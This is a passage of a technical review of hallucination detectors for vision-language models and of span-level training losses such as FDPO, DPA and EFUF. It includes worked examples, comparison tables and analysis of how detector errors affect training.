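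A perfect answer scores 0, and higher scores are worse. For example, an answer scores 0.40 if the detector gives its two sentences 90 and 50 percent probabilities of being free of hallucination. The scores come from the three-class model because the two-class one rated subjective remarks as almost certainly free of hallucination, so selecting with it would have favoured answers that say little about the image.

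To test the selection, people marked descriptions of 50 new COCO images under the same instructions as before. The table gives the share of words that were truthful, excluding subjective analysis.

| Generator | Selection | Truthful content |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | None | 0.71 |
| InstructBLIP | Best of 16 | 0.82 |
| InstructBLIP | Best of 64 | 0.87 |
| InstructBLIP | Worst of 64 | 0.53 |
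| LLaVA | None | 0.81 |
| LLaVA | Best of 16 | 0.83 |
| mPLUG-Owl | None | 0.48 |
| mPLUG-Owl | Best of 16 | 0.71 |

The gap between the best and worst of 64 shows that InstructBLIP could already write fairly accurate descriptions and that the detector could identify them. The detector also worked on two models whose answers were not in its training data. By these scores, the share of untruthful content fell by about 15 percent for LLaVA and 44 percent for mPLUG-Owl. The paper's abstract gives 57 percent for mPLUG-Owl, which doesn't match its table.

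The test used only fifty images. The measure also does not account for coverage, so some of the gain could come from selecting answers that mention less. Best-of-64 requires generating 64 answers for every one the user sees. Gunjal and colleagues call this prohibitively slow for real use and suggest training the generator against the detector as the next step.

### Finding the boundaries

A detector can work without given boundaries if every token is labeled. *TLDR* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) does this with two open models, PaliGemma-3B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. As in the M-HalDetect models, a small new layer replaces the output layer, but it gives each token its own probability of being right, and the loss covers all of them. A wrong span is then a run of tokens that the model classifies as wrong.

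Marking every token by hand would be very expensive, so the training data are synthetic. A text-only language model, Llama-3.1-70B, introduced small errors into accurate captions and answers, such as turning one duck into four or swapping the colours of two objects. The errors covered eight categories, and a second prompt checked that each change was a real difference of the intended kind. Comparing the original and altered versions gives a label for each token.

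The resulting detectors labelled 98.6 and 98.9 percent of tokens correctly, but a detector that never flags anything would also score above 95, because more than 95 percent of the tokens are correct. Average precision is more informative. It summarises precision, the share of flagged tokens that are wrong, over all possible thresholds. The smaller model scored only 41.3 out of 100 and the larger one 45.7, while GPT-4o, prompted to do the same task, scored 19.7. Spatial relations were the hardest category.

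Training on token labels also made the detector slightly better at judging whole answers. With PaliGemma, the detector trained on token labels classified 83.1 percent of answers correctly, compared with 81.1 percent for one trained on the same data with a single label per answer. With Llama, the figures were 88.2 and 86.7 percent.

*HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) presents a dataset of 155,953 samples that range from one-word answers to paragraphs. GPT-4 inserted false details into correct texts to imitate known errors of vision-language models, such as giving one object the colour of another. Some of these details are wrong answers that LLaVA and InstructBLIP had given. People checked 100 samples from each of the dataset's three parts and found that 91 percent of the tokens labelled as hallucinated were wrong, so even a perfect detector would have some correct judgements marked as errors.

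HalLoc's labels often cover more than the error, including the object when an attribute is wrong and both objects when a relation is wrong. In the broccoli caption, HalLoc would label "shirt", "man" and "table" along with "blue" and "in front of". These wider labels are reasonable for warning a reader about a doubtful claim, but training against them would also lower the probability of three words for things that are in the picture.

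The detector, HalLocalizer, uses VisualBERT, a small model that reads the image and text together and in both directions, rather than a converted generator. Its four output layers estimate the probability of an object, attribute, relation or scene error at each token. On captions, it reached a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.71 across all error types. A simpler method, flagging tokens to which the generator gave a low probability, reached a precision of only 0.12 and a recall of 0.30. On one-word answers, HalLocalizer's F1 was 0.95, but about 91 percent of the words in that part of the dataset are wrong, so flagging every word would score the same.

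These tests use inserted errors. Wada, Matsuda and colleagues (2025) introduce a detector, *ZINA*, and a dataset, VisionHall. The dataset instead contains 6,854 descriptions written by twelve models, in which 211 annotators marked the errors. It also contains 20,000 synthetic examples, which include errors that depend on each other, such as an invented apple followed by a false claim about its location.

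ZINA uses two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open model. The first lists the wrong phrases and their types. An ordinary program then tags each phrase in the answer, and the second copy reviews the tagged phrase in context and suggests a correction. A program inserts the tags because a language model that has to copy out the whole answer while tagging it can change words, and one misplaced tag can cause errors in the rest. ZINA reached an F1 of 45.2, compared with 29.4 for GPT-4o and 21.9 for a single copy that did every step with the same training budget.

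Every method in this comparison also received a human-written description of the image. GPT-4o scored almost as well without the image (27.0) as with it, which suggests that it mostly compared the answer with the description. ZINA therefore can't label new images unless someone first describes them in detail. Wada and colleagues also report that ZINA often misses errors.

ZINA beat HalLocalizer in three of four categories on HalLoc's captions, with F1 scores between 0.64 and 0.92. The scoring rules differ, but the drop to 0.45 on real model output suggests that inserted errors are considerably easier to find than errors models make themselves.

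More recent detectors don't need a reference description. Kulakov, Solikhov and Bondarenko (2026), in *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions*, built one on Gemma-4-12B for a shared task on finding wrong spans in four languages. Because the model reads left to right, it would have to judge whether "blue" is wrong in "a blue shirt" before reading "shirt". They therefore put the answer in the prompt twice and take the vectors from the second copy, where every token can draw on the complete first copy. On English answers that contained errors, in data they had not used for any decision, this raised the overlap between predicted and true spans from 0.235 to 0.294.

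The measure is intersection over union, which is the number of characters in both the predicted and the correct span divided by the number in either. Marking "blue shirt" instead of "blue" scores 0.4, since four of the ten characters are right. The system averaged 0.44 over the four languages, compared with 0.19 for the organisers' baseline, and ranked fifth or sixth in each language. Finding exact span boundaries is evidently still hard in late 2026.

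Kulakov and colleagues also tested whether the detector uses the image at all. On the same English data, its overlap was 0.381 with the correct image, 0.271 without an image and 0.211 with an image from another example. A detector that never flags anything gets 0.210, presumably because it scores full marks on answers without errors. The text alone therefore gives some clues, but most of the detector's advantage over that baseline depends on the image.

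Speed also matters if the aim is to label training data. *SpanCalib-VLM* (2026) compares models that write out a list of wrong spans with taggers that score every token in one pass. The listed spans overlap well with the true ones, but the models that write them are overconfident and can take up to 23 seconds per answer. At that rate, labeling 100,000 answers would take almost four weeks on one machine. Taggers are much faster and their probabilities are more reliable, but they tend to set span boundaries conservatively.

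### Signals inside the generator

A different approach is to look inside the generator while it writes. The vision encoder divides the image into a grid of patches, for example 24 by 24, and at each step the language model distributes its attention over these patches and the text so far. If the image contains a fork, we would expect the model to attend to the patches that show it when writing "fork".

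Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, turn this idea into two scores for each object word. The attention dispersion score measures how scattered the attention is. They average the attention over the parallel "heads" of a layer, keep the 10 percent of patches with the most attention, join neighbouring ones into blobs and discard the very small blobs. These small blobs are often attention sinks, irrelevant spots that attract attention whatever the word. With $m$ for the share of attention in the remaining blobs, and $\hat H$ for the entropy of the attention outside the top patches, scaled to lie between 0 (all on one patch) and 1 (spread evenly), the score is

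$$\text{ADS}=(1-m)\,\hat H$$

Suppose 60 percent of the attention for "plate" falls on one blob and the rest has an entropy of 0.8. The score is 0.32. For "fork", with 15 percent of the attention in blobs and an entropy of 0.95 for the rest, the score is 0.81.

The other score, cross-modal grounding consistency, measures whether any part of the image resembles the word. It takes the cosine similarity between the word's internal vector $h$ and the vector $v_p$ of each patch, and averages the $k$ highest values:

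$$\text{CGC}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{p\in\text{top-}k}\frac{h\cdot v_p}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v_p\rVert}$$

The two scores can conflict. For example, a model might attend to one compact region that doesn't look like a fork, which would give low dispersion but also low similarity.

Nguyen and colleagues calculated both scores in every layer and trained a small classifier on them, using captions of 4,000 COCO images in which GPT-4o had labelled the object phrases. Their best classifier had precision and recall of 0.82 and 0.81 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.86 and 0.83 for Qwen2.5-VL, and 0.88 and 0.91 for InternVL-2.5. HalLocalizer, retrained on the same task, had F1 scores between 0.67 and 0.73. These numbers aren't comparable with results on full text, because the classifier only judges object phrases, which are wrong far more often than the average word. On POPE's yes/no questions, where only 6 percent of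 LLaVA's answers in the test were wrong, F1 was 0.41. The method also doesn't check spatial phrases such as "in front of".

A more general reason to be careful with internal signals is that hallucinations become more common towards the end of a caption, so a detector can do well just by flagging late words. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven existing detectors with a rule that looks only at how many tokens precede the object. Averaged over six models, the position rule ranked a random wrong object as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one 79.7 percent of the time, compared with 81.3 percent for the best detector and 50 percent for guessing.

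One of the seven, SVAR, adds up a word's attention to the image. When Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object, SVAR predicted that the object was less likely to be hallucinated, and about 93 percent of this change came from the object's new position alone. Replacing the image with a blank grey one hardly affected SVAR's performance with LLaVA-1.5-13B. When they asked the same model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, so that hallucinations came earlier, SVAR's performance fell to nearly chance level.

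Nguyen and colleagues did not compare their two scores with a position rule, and Chen and colleagues did not test those scores. The similarity score is probably safer than the dispersion score, because position explained only about 20 percent of the change for a related detector that compares a word with the image patches. The dispersion score depends on attention, like SVAR, although it measures the pattern more than the total. *HaloProbe* (2026) explicitly gives the detector a word's position and repetition as separate inputs, next to the attention features.

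A position shortcut would do more damage in training than in a benchmark. If most penalties fall on late words whatever the image shows, the model's simplest way to avoid them is to stop earlier, which would also lower its CHAIR scores.

### Which detectors have trained a generator

Few of the detectors above have been used to train a model. Gunjal and colleagues used theirs only to select answers, and they trained InstructBLIP directly on the human labels. HalLocalizer, Nguyen and colleagues' classifier and the shared-task system have so far been used only for detection, and Wada and colleagues tested ZINA on detection and on correcting captions. Even in text-only work, *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) built its detector to locate errors and mentions token-level rewards as a possible use.

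TLDR is a partial exception. Training the detector also added a correction to the weights of the layers it shares with the generator. Fu and colleagues restored the original output layer and kept a fraction of this correction. With a quarter of it, the share of hallucinated tokens fell from 4.44 to 0.17 percent in PaliGemma's captions and from 0.073 to 0.066 percent in Llama's. But they measured these shares with TLDR itself, and a model that shares the detector's training will tend to avoid what the detector flags, whether or not the flags are correct.

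Separate benchmarks give better evidence. With a quarter of the correction, PaliGemma's accuracy on questions about spatial relations rose from 78.3 to 80.4 percent, and Llama's accuracy on counting questions rose from 55.0 to 67.5 percent. With the full correction, PaliGemma's spatial accuracy fell to 2.1 percent, so the method is sensitive to the correction's strength. Fu and colleagues did not use the token scores as rewards.

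TLDR also has two uses that don't require training the generator. When GPT-4V was shown which tokens TLDR had flagged in 25 captions, it revised 21 of the captions, and human judges considered 12 of the revisions better and two worse. Without the marks, it revised 15, of which two were better and two worse. Human annotators took 33 seconds to correct a caption with the marks and 111 seconds without them. This comparison measured only speed, and annotators who rely on the marks may overlook errors that the detector missed.

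Other projects have used detectors in training. Xiao and colleagues used the detector they trained on GPT-4 and GPT-4V labels to build preference pairs, and FGAIF uses separate reward models for different types of error in reinforcement learning. *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation*, by Gu, Wang and colleagues, takes its training signal from the generator itself. It compares the generator's predictions for each token when given the original image and when given a corrupted one, and uses the difference as that token's reward. This needs no labels, but the reward measures how much a token depends on the image, so it can be high even when the model has misread the image.

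### What detector errors do to the training data

HalLocalizer's results on captions make a convenient example. The captions average 57.53 words, of which 2.72 are wrong. With a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.71, the labels for 1,000 such captions would look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong words | 1,931 | 789 | 2,720 |
| Correct words | 751 | 54,059 | 54,810 |
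| Total | 2,682 | 54,848 | 57,530 |

More than 97 percent of the words have the right label, but 751 of the flagged words, or 28 percent, are correct. A loss that lowers the probability of flagged words would penalise these correct words too. If the loss also raises the probability of the unflagged words, it reinforces 789 errors, which are only 1.4 percent of the unflagged words but 29 percent of all the errors in the data.

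In the broccoli caption, a detector of roughly this quality might correctly flag "blue" and "in front of", wrongly flag "plate", and miss the error "fork". Four of the five words it flags are errors, and it finds four of the five errors in the caption. Training would then discourage the model from mentioning a plate that is on the table, and might encourage the incorrect word "fork".

The damage also depends on how the detector's output becomes training data. The detector in this example flags about 1.4 percent of correct words. If its false alarms were independent, a rule that rejects any caption with a flagged word would throw out more than half of all flawless captions of this length. False alarms probably come in clusters, which would make the share smaller.

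A detector's random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, but systematic ones, such as regularly missing spatial relations or flagging unusual objects, don't. Leaving words with uncertain labels out of the loss should help. Similarly, Peng and colleagues got their best results by ignoring objects on which two detectors disagreed. Identifying uncertain labels requires reliable probabilities, and HalLocalizer's were much less reliable on hallucinated words than on correct ones.

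A detector's precision also falls as the generator improves. Suppose training reduces the share of wrong words from 4.7 to 1 percent, while the detector still finds 71 percent of them and still flags 1.4 percent of the correct ones. In 1,000 new captions, it would flag about 408 wrong words and 780 correct ones. Its precision would drop from 72 to 34 percent, and a second round of training would mostly penalize correct words. A higher threshold would remove some false alarms, but the detector would then miss more errors.

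## Losses that act only on the marked span

The most direct way to use labels on the wrong words in an answer is a loss that treats those words differently from the rest. Ordinary DPO applies one coefficient to the whole answer, but three published losses make this distinction. Fine-grained DPO gives each segment its own target, Data-augmented Phrase-level Alignment contrasts a false phrase with a true one, and EFUF reverses the ordinary training objective on the clause that contains the error.

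### A target for each segment

M-HalDetect contains marked segments of single descriptions and no preference pairs, so Gunjal and colleagues could not train on it with DPO as it stands. Their variant, FDPO, drops the second answer and compares each segment with the reference model's view of the same segment:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FDPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta k)\big],\qquad k=\begin{cases}r & \text{if the segment is preferred}\\-r & \text{if it is dispreferred}\end{cases}$$

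$$r=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $y$ is one segment, and $x$ is the image, the prompt and the answer up to that segment. The other symbols mean the same as in DPO. Accurate segments are preferred and inaccurate ones dispreferred. Segments of any other class have no term in the loss, but they remain in $x$ for later segments.

The broccoli caption would split into six segments. "Blue", "in front of" and "fork" are dispreferred, and the three stretches of correct text around them are preferred. Each token's probability depends only on earlier text, so one forward pass through the caption gives every token's log-probability. Adding these up within each segment and subtracting the reference model's sums gives all six values of $r$.

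DPO's reward formula includes a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two answers are compared. FDPO drops the second answer and scores a single segment, so the term no longer cancels, and FDPO in effect assumes it is zero. It rewards the model for making a wrong segment less likely than it used to be, regardless of what the model would write there instead.

Gunjal and colleagues trained InstructBLIP with $\beta=0.5$ and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for at most five epochs. They updated only the output layer and the QFormer, the module that picks out image features relevant to the prompt. They evaluated the trained model on 50 COCO images, using the same method as for best-of-n selection. The table gives the share of truthful words and the detector's score, for which lower is better.

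| Training | Temperature | Truthful content | Detector score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| FDPO, analysis ignored | 0 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| FDPO, analysis ignored | 1 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| FDPO, analysis penalised | 0 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| FDPO, analysis penalised | 1 | 0.58 | 1.03 |

At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, hallucinated content fell from 29 to 17 percent. This is about as good as best-of-16 selection but requires generating only one answer. At temperature 1, where the model samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, 25 percent of the content was still wrong. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this is still better than the untrained model at temperature 0. But they give no figure for the untrained model at temperature 1, so the size of the improvement under sampling is unknown. Sampling would probably weaken the result, since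 it produces less probable words that the training data may never have marked.

With only fifty captions, chance could also affect the averages a lot. If the share of wrong words varies between captions with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a guess, each average has a standard error of about 3 points. The 12-point gain at temperature 0 would then probably be real, but the 4-point gap between FDPO at temperature 1 and the untrained model could easily be noise.

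The evaluation again did not measure coverage. Gunjal and colleagues noticed hints of overfitting, with descriptions slightly more generic than before and perhaps less precise. The loss may contribute to this. Most of InstructBLIP's text was accurate, so FDPO makes most of the words it trains on more likely. Those words come from the model's own descriptions, so training would tend to make the model more certain of phrases it already favours.

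### When subjective remarks count as errors

In the second version of FDPO, Gunjal and colleagues treated subjective analysis as dispreferred. This removed the whole benefit at temperature 0. At temperature 1, the share of wrong content was 42 percent, compared with 25 percent for the version that ignored analysis.

They suspect that the answers became longer. InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis, followed by the end-of-text token. If training makes that closing sentence less likely, it also removes the model's usual way of stopping. The model then keeps describing the image after it has run out of accurate details, and invents new ones.

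If that explanation is right, penalizing one span can cause errors in unmarked text, and the choice of which segments to ignore can matter as much as the labels for right and wrong. A remark that can't be checked against the image may still have a function in the answer, even if it is useless as information.

### A false phrase against its true counterpart

Sarkar and colleagues had a correct version of every false phrase, because they made their training data by swapping phrases in correct descriptions. Data-augmented Phrase-level Alignment, or DPA, uses both. For each pair $i$, write $P_i^c$ for the probability of the correct phrase and $P_i^h$ for that of the hallucinated one. Each is the product of the probabilities of the phrase's tokens, given the image, the prompt and the preceding text in its own version of the answer. With $N$ such pairs in an answer, the alignment loss is

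$$\mathcal{L}_a=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log\frac{P_i^c}{P_i^c+P_i^h}$$

For the broccoli caption, the pairs would be "white" and "blue", "behind" and "in front of", and "spoon" and "fork". The loss has no separate term for the words that the two versions share.

Each term can be rewritten as $-\log\sigma(\log P_i^c-\log P_i^h)$, which is the DPO loss with $\beta=1$, applied to a phrase and without the reference model. The DPA loss therefore depends on how much more likely the true phrase is than the false one, while the DPO loss depends on how much that gap has grown since training began. As a result, a pair that the model already had right before training contributes little to the DPA loss from the start.

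Without a reference model, nothing in this loss prevents the model from drifting. Sarkar and colleagues add a second term, computed on separate reference answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_d=\sum_{j}\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x_r,y_{r,<j})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x_r,y_{r,<j})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x_r,y_{r,<j})}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPA}}=\mathcal{L}_a+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_d$$

The prompt and answer $(x_r,y_r)$ come from the reference data, $j$ indexes positions in the answer, and $v$ indexes the vocabulary, as in the published pseudocode. The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly the term keeps the model from changing.

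This is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which weights each term by the reference model's probability. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the trained model gives it 0.05. That token adds $0.5\log 10$, or about 1.15, to the forward divergence. In the reverse direction, which reinforcement learning from human feedback normally uses, the weight would be the trained model's low probability, so the token would hardly count. The forward version thus penalises the trained model for giving low probability to tokens that were likely under the reference model. Sarkar and colleagues chose it because DPA doesn't sample from the model during training. They also cite work in which the reverse version led to less varied text.

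### Training set-up and the weight on the reference term

Sarkar and colleagues trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and the 13-billion-parameter version of VILA-1.5. They froze the vision encoder and the projection layer, and trained the language model only through LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights. They made one pass over their synthetic data, in 342 steps with batches of 64. This took 1.5 hours on four A100 GPUs for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3 hours for the larger ones.

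*Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment for Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025) uses a random subset of LLaVA-1.5's own instruction data as its reference answers, which are available in its code repository. With these answers, 41.4 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's captions contained a hallucinated object on CHAIR, down from 50.0 percent before training. The figure was 47.4 percent when the reference answers were instead the correct descriptions from the new training data. Measuring drift on text that the model originally learned from seems to better show what the model could lose. Using the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA as the reference for the smaller model was also worse, at 45.2 percent.

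The weight $\alpha$ needs tuning for each model. In one example at 0.01, the 7-billion-parameter model was asked for a one-sentence caption of a painting and repeated phrases about a pink house and a large white house until the output ended. In another, its text was fluent but left out a man's tie and a girl's dress, which it described at the default weight. Above 0.4, the model behaved much like the untrained one. Sarkar and colleagues chose 0.4 for this model, 0.5 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA and 0.2 for VILA.

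They chose these values while watching the scores on MME-Hall, a set of yes/no questions on existence, count, position and colour. They also report results on MME-Hall, so the gains there are probably slightly overstated. POPE, the other set of yes/no questions, needed a different value. At the default weights, both LLaVA models scored about one point below their untrained versions (84.8 and 84.9, compared with 85.9). With $\alpha=0.005$ they reached 87.1 and 87.9, but this is half the weight at which the smaller model's captions could degenerate, so the best POPE scores and the fluent captions come from different models.

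In another of their ablations, the 7-billion-parameter model was trained only on pairs of descriptions. Its F1 on AMBER's yes/no questions was 74.1, no better than the 74.7 it had before training. Adding 1,510 yes/no examples, about 7 percent of the data, raised this to 83.4. In those examples the "phrase" is the entire answer, so the phrase-level loss is the same as a loss on the whole response. Training on the descriptions did reduce hallucination in captions, but most of the yes/no gain can't be credited to applying the loss to spans.

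### One phrase under both losses

Suppose the model starts by giving "fork" in the broccoli caption a probability of 0.20 and "spoon", the true word, a probability of 0.30. FDPO compares the probability of "fork" with its starting value, and DPA compares it with that of "spoon".

At the start of FDPO training, $r=0$ and the loss is $\log 2=0.693$. After the fork's probability has dropped to 0.10, $r=\log 0.5$. With $\beta=0.5$, the loss is

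$$-\log\sigma(-0.5\log 0.5)=\log(1+\sqrt{0.5})=0.535$$

DPA starts at $-\log\frac{0.30}{0.30+0.20}=0.511$. With the fork at 0.10 and the spoon still at 0.30, it is $-\log\frac{0.30}{0.30+0.10}=0.288$.

The values of the two losses aren't comparable, so the table gives the derivative of each loss with respect to the log-probability of "fork", which measures how strongly the loss still pushes that probability down. The derivative is $\beta\sigma(\beta r)$ for FDPO and $P^h/(P^c+P^h)$ for DPA.

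| Probability of "fork" | FDPO loss | FDPO push | DPA loss | DPA push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.511 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.535 | 0.21 | 0.288 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 0.275 | 0.12 | 0.065 | 0.06 |

DPA pushes harder than FDPO at first, but its push weakens sooner. Once "fork" is fifteen times less likely than "spoon", DPA has little of its initial push left, while FDPO still has almost half.

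The difference is larger for errors that the model was already unlikely to make. If "fork" starts at 0.01, FDPO's push is again 0.25, because it depends only on the change since the start, while DPA's is 0.03. Each method suits the data it uses. Gunjal and colleagues penalise words that InstructBLIP generated, which were usually not very improbable. Sarkar and colleagues' false phrases are synthetic, and the model learns very little from the improbable ones because their loss barely pushes against them.

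The calculation held "spoon" at 0.30, but DPA raises the true phrase as strongly as it lowers the false one. Because the loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, it would also reach 0.288 if "spoon" rose to 0.60 while "fork" stayed at 0.20, or if both fell, to 0.15 and 0.05. DPO has the same weakness with whole answers, whose probabilities can both fall. The reference term acts on other text and only indirectly discourages such a decline.

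### Phrases of unequal length

Multiplying a phrase's token probabilities gives the probability of writing exactly that phrase, which tends to be lower for longer phrases. Suppose the false phrase were "pair of tongs", each of its three tokens had a probability of 0.5, and "spoon" had 0.30 as before. The product would be 0.125 and DPA's push would be 0.29, compared with 0.63 for a single-token false phrase with a probability of 0.5. The longer phrase gets a smaller push, as if little correction were still needed, even though each of its tokens is more likely than "spoon".

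The reverse happens when the correct phrase is the longer one. If it has three tokens with probability 0.5 each and "fork" has probability 0.20, the push is 0.62, even though "fork" is less likely than any of the three tokens. DPA therefore pushes hardest on short errors with long corrections.

An alternative is to average the log-probabilities over the tokens of a phrase. *Focus Matters* (2026) does this to measure how likely a hallucinated object phrase is, although it doesn't train on the result. Averaging also has a drawback, because it can overstate how likely a word is when the tokenizer splits it into pieces. If "tooth" has a probability of 0.10 and "pick" follows it with 0.99, the model writes "toothpick" about one time in ten, but the average corresponds to a probability of 0.31 per token. The product of the token probabilities is a better measure of how often this error appears,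 though the average is fairer when the model makes several real choices within a phrase.

Sarkar and colleagues varied the weight, the data and the reference model in their ablations, but not this. Most of their swaps replace a phrase with a similar one, such as "white shirt" with "black dress", so the lengths will often be similar and the distortion small. Some swaps are less well matched. For a picture of fruit, the candidate replacements for "pear" included "hair" and "gummed label".

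FDPO has a different problem with length. Its ratio to the reference model starts at 1 for a segment of any length, so long segments have no disadvantage at first, but changes add up over the tokens. If training makes every token 10 percent less likely, the push on a one-token segment falls from 0.25 to 0.24, while the push on a 30-token segment falls to 0.09. The push on a long segment can therefore weaken even if the one wrong noun in it is nearly as likely as before. This makes tight boundaries more important than they might seem, and annotators are not good at drawing them.

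DPA's phrases are tight, but the loss computes the probability of each false phrase after all the false phrases that precede it, and the detailed descriptions average 71 words and 11 altered phrases. In the skateboarding example, the skate park also becomes a roller rink, and "roller rink" is the natural continuation of "rollerblading in a". Penalising it there might teach the model to rely on the image again after a mistake, which would be useful. But the penalty might be mostly wasted, since the model would rarely write the preceding false text by itself.

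### Where the freed probability goes

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so when "fork" becomes less likely, something else becomes more likely, and FDPO does not specify what. Suppose, in a less favourable case than before, that the table has a spoon on it but no knife or fork. After "broccoli and a", the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "knife", 0.20 to "fork" and 0.15 to "spoon", with the remaining 0.35 spread thinly over thousands of other words.

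The model computes these probabilities from a score $z_v$ for each token $v$. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to the scores is

$$\frac{\partial\log p_i}{\partial z_j}=\mathbb{1}[i=j]-p_j$$

where $\mathbb{1}[i=j]$ is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. A step that lowers $\log p_{\text{fork}}$ thus reduces the fork's score and raises every other score in proportion to that token's current probability. "Knife" gets the largest increase.

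With a contrastive loss, the step follows the difference between two such derivatives, one for "spoon" and one for "fork". The $p_j$ terms cancel, so the score for "spoon" rises, the score for "fork" falls by the same amount, and the other scores stay the same. The table shows the result of one step on the scores, just large enough to halve the probability of "fork".

| Next word | Before | After penalising "fork" alone | After contrasting "fork" with "spoon" |
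|---|---|---|---|
| knife (false) | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| fork (false) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| spoon (true) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| all other words | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Penalising "fork" alone reduces the combined probability of the two false utensils, "fork" and "knife", only from 0.50 to 0.48, because most of the probability that "fork" loses goes to "knife". Naming the correction, "spoon", reduces the combined probability to 0.39. If "spoon" had been the most likely alternative instead of "knife", the penalty alone would have worked well, because "spoon" would have received most of the freed probability.

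This calculation is simplified. Real training changes parameters that many words and images share, and the cancellation is exact only when both phrases are single tokens that follow identical text. In DPA, at most the first swapped phrase of an answer meets that condition. But the general tendency, called the squeezing effect, is well established. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proves that when a negative gradient lowers the probability of one output, the most probable of the others always gains. The effect is stronger when the penalised output was already unlikely. *SPS* (2026) explains for reinforcement learning that the penalised token's probability then barely changes, and the update mainly shifts probability from nearly all tokens to the dominant one.

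FDPO partly protects against this because it also makes segments marked as accurate more likely. M-HalDetect has four descriptions of each image, so another description may mention the spoon in one of those segments. But that makes "spoon" more likely in a different sentence, and only indirectly at the point where the model wrote "fork". Gunjal and colleagues suspected that penalising analysis led to longer answers, which would be another case of freed probability going to unhelpful text.

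One remedy is to weaken the penalty as an error becomes rare. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, multiply the rejected answer's term in DPO by a "cooling weight":

$$w=\sigma\left(\frac{\bar\ell-\ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the answer's average log-probability per token, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ is the level below which an answer counts as easy to reject, and $\tau$ sets how gradual the change is. Answers well below the floor have almost no influence. DPO reduces its own penalty once a pair is in the right order, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it does so too slowly for moderately unlikely answers.

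On COCO captions, a two-stage method that includes this weight, tested on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 142.6 on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, compared with 136.9 for ordinary DPO. The method applies the weight to complete answers, and CIDEr is only loosely related to hallucination, so the weight's value for marked spans is still unknown. The weight would be easy to add to FDPO.

### Unlearning the clause

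EFUF (Xing, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) needs neither pairs nor a reference model. It is based on machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget particular data or behaviour.

Xing and colleagues label objects using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They slide a window over the image and take the best score for each object that the vision-language model mentions. An object scoring above 32 is labelled real, and one scoring below 23 is labelled hallucinated. In 200 hand-labelled captions, at most 2.3 percent of the objects beyond either threshold were mislabelled. But the average scores of real and hallucinated objects were only about three points apart, and both lie between the thresholds, so many objects get no label.

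The unit of training is the stretch of text between punctuation marks that contains the object. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{sent}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}}$ is the ordinary loss for imitating text, averaged over the tokens of clauses with real objects. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}$ is the same loss on clauses with hallucinated objects, with its sign reversed so that training makes those clauses less likely. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sent}}$ is the ordinary loss on complete answers that score well on average, included to keep the text fluent. Xing and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 0.3 and $\lambda_2$ to 0.2, and trained only the layers that connect the vision encoder to the language model. Training MiniGPT-4, an early open model, took three hours on one A100.

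The table gives results before and after training. People judged 100 answers from each model, and GPT-4 rated how much of the image's main content the descriptions conveyed.

| Model | CHAIRs (%) | Answers with a hallucination, by human judgement (%) | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 45.9 → 38.9 | 69 → 45 | 86.7 → 87.5 |
| LLaVA | 52.8 → 41.9 | 42 → 24 | 93.7 → 93.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 71.1 → 40.5 | 60 → 46 | 91.1 → 90.0 |
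| ShareGPT4V | 46.8 → 36.9 | 31 → 14 | 89.6 → 91.1 |

These reductions are sizeable for so little computation, and the informativeness ratings suggest that the models didn't achieve them by saying much less. But the third part of the loss is essential. Without it, MiniGPT-4's CHAIRs dropped further, to 36.1, but its sentences became fragmented and largely unreadable. BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with human captions, still went up. Raising $\lambda_1$ from 0.3 to 0.4 similarly lowered ShareGPT4V's CHAIRs from 36.9 to 21.0, but the model lost much of its ability to write long, informative sentences.

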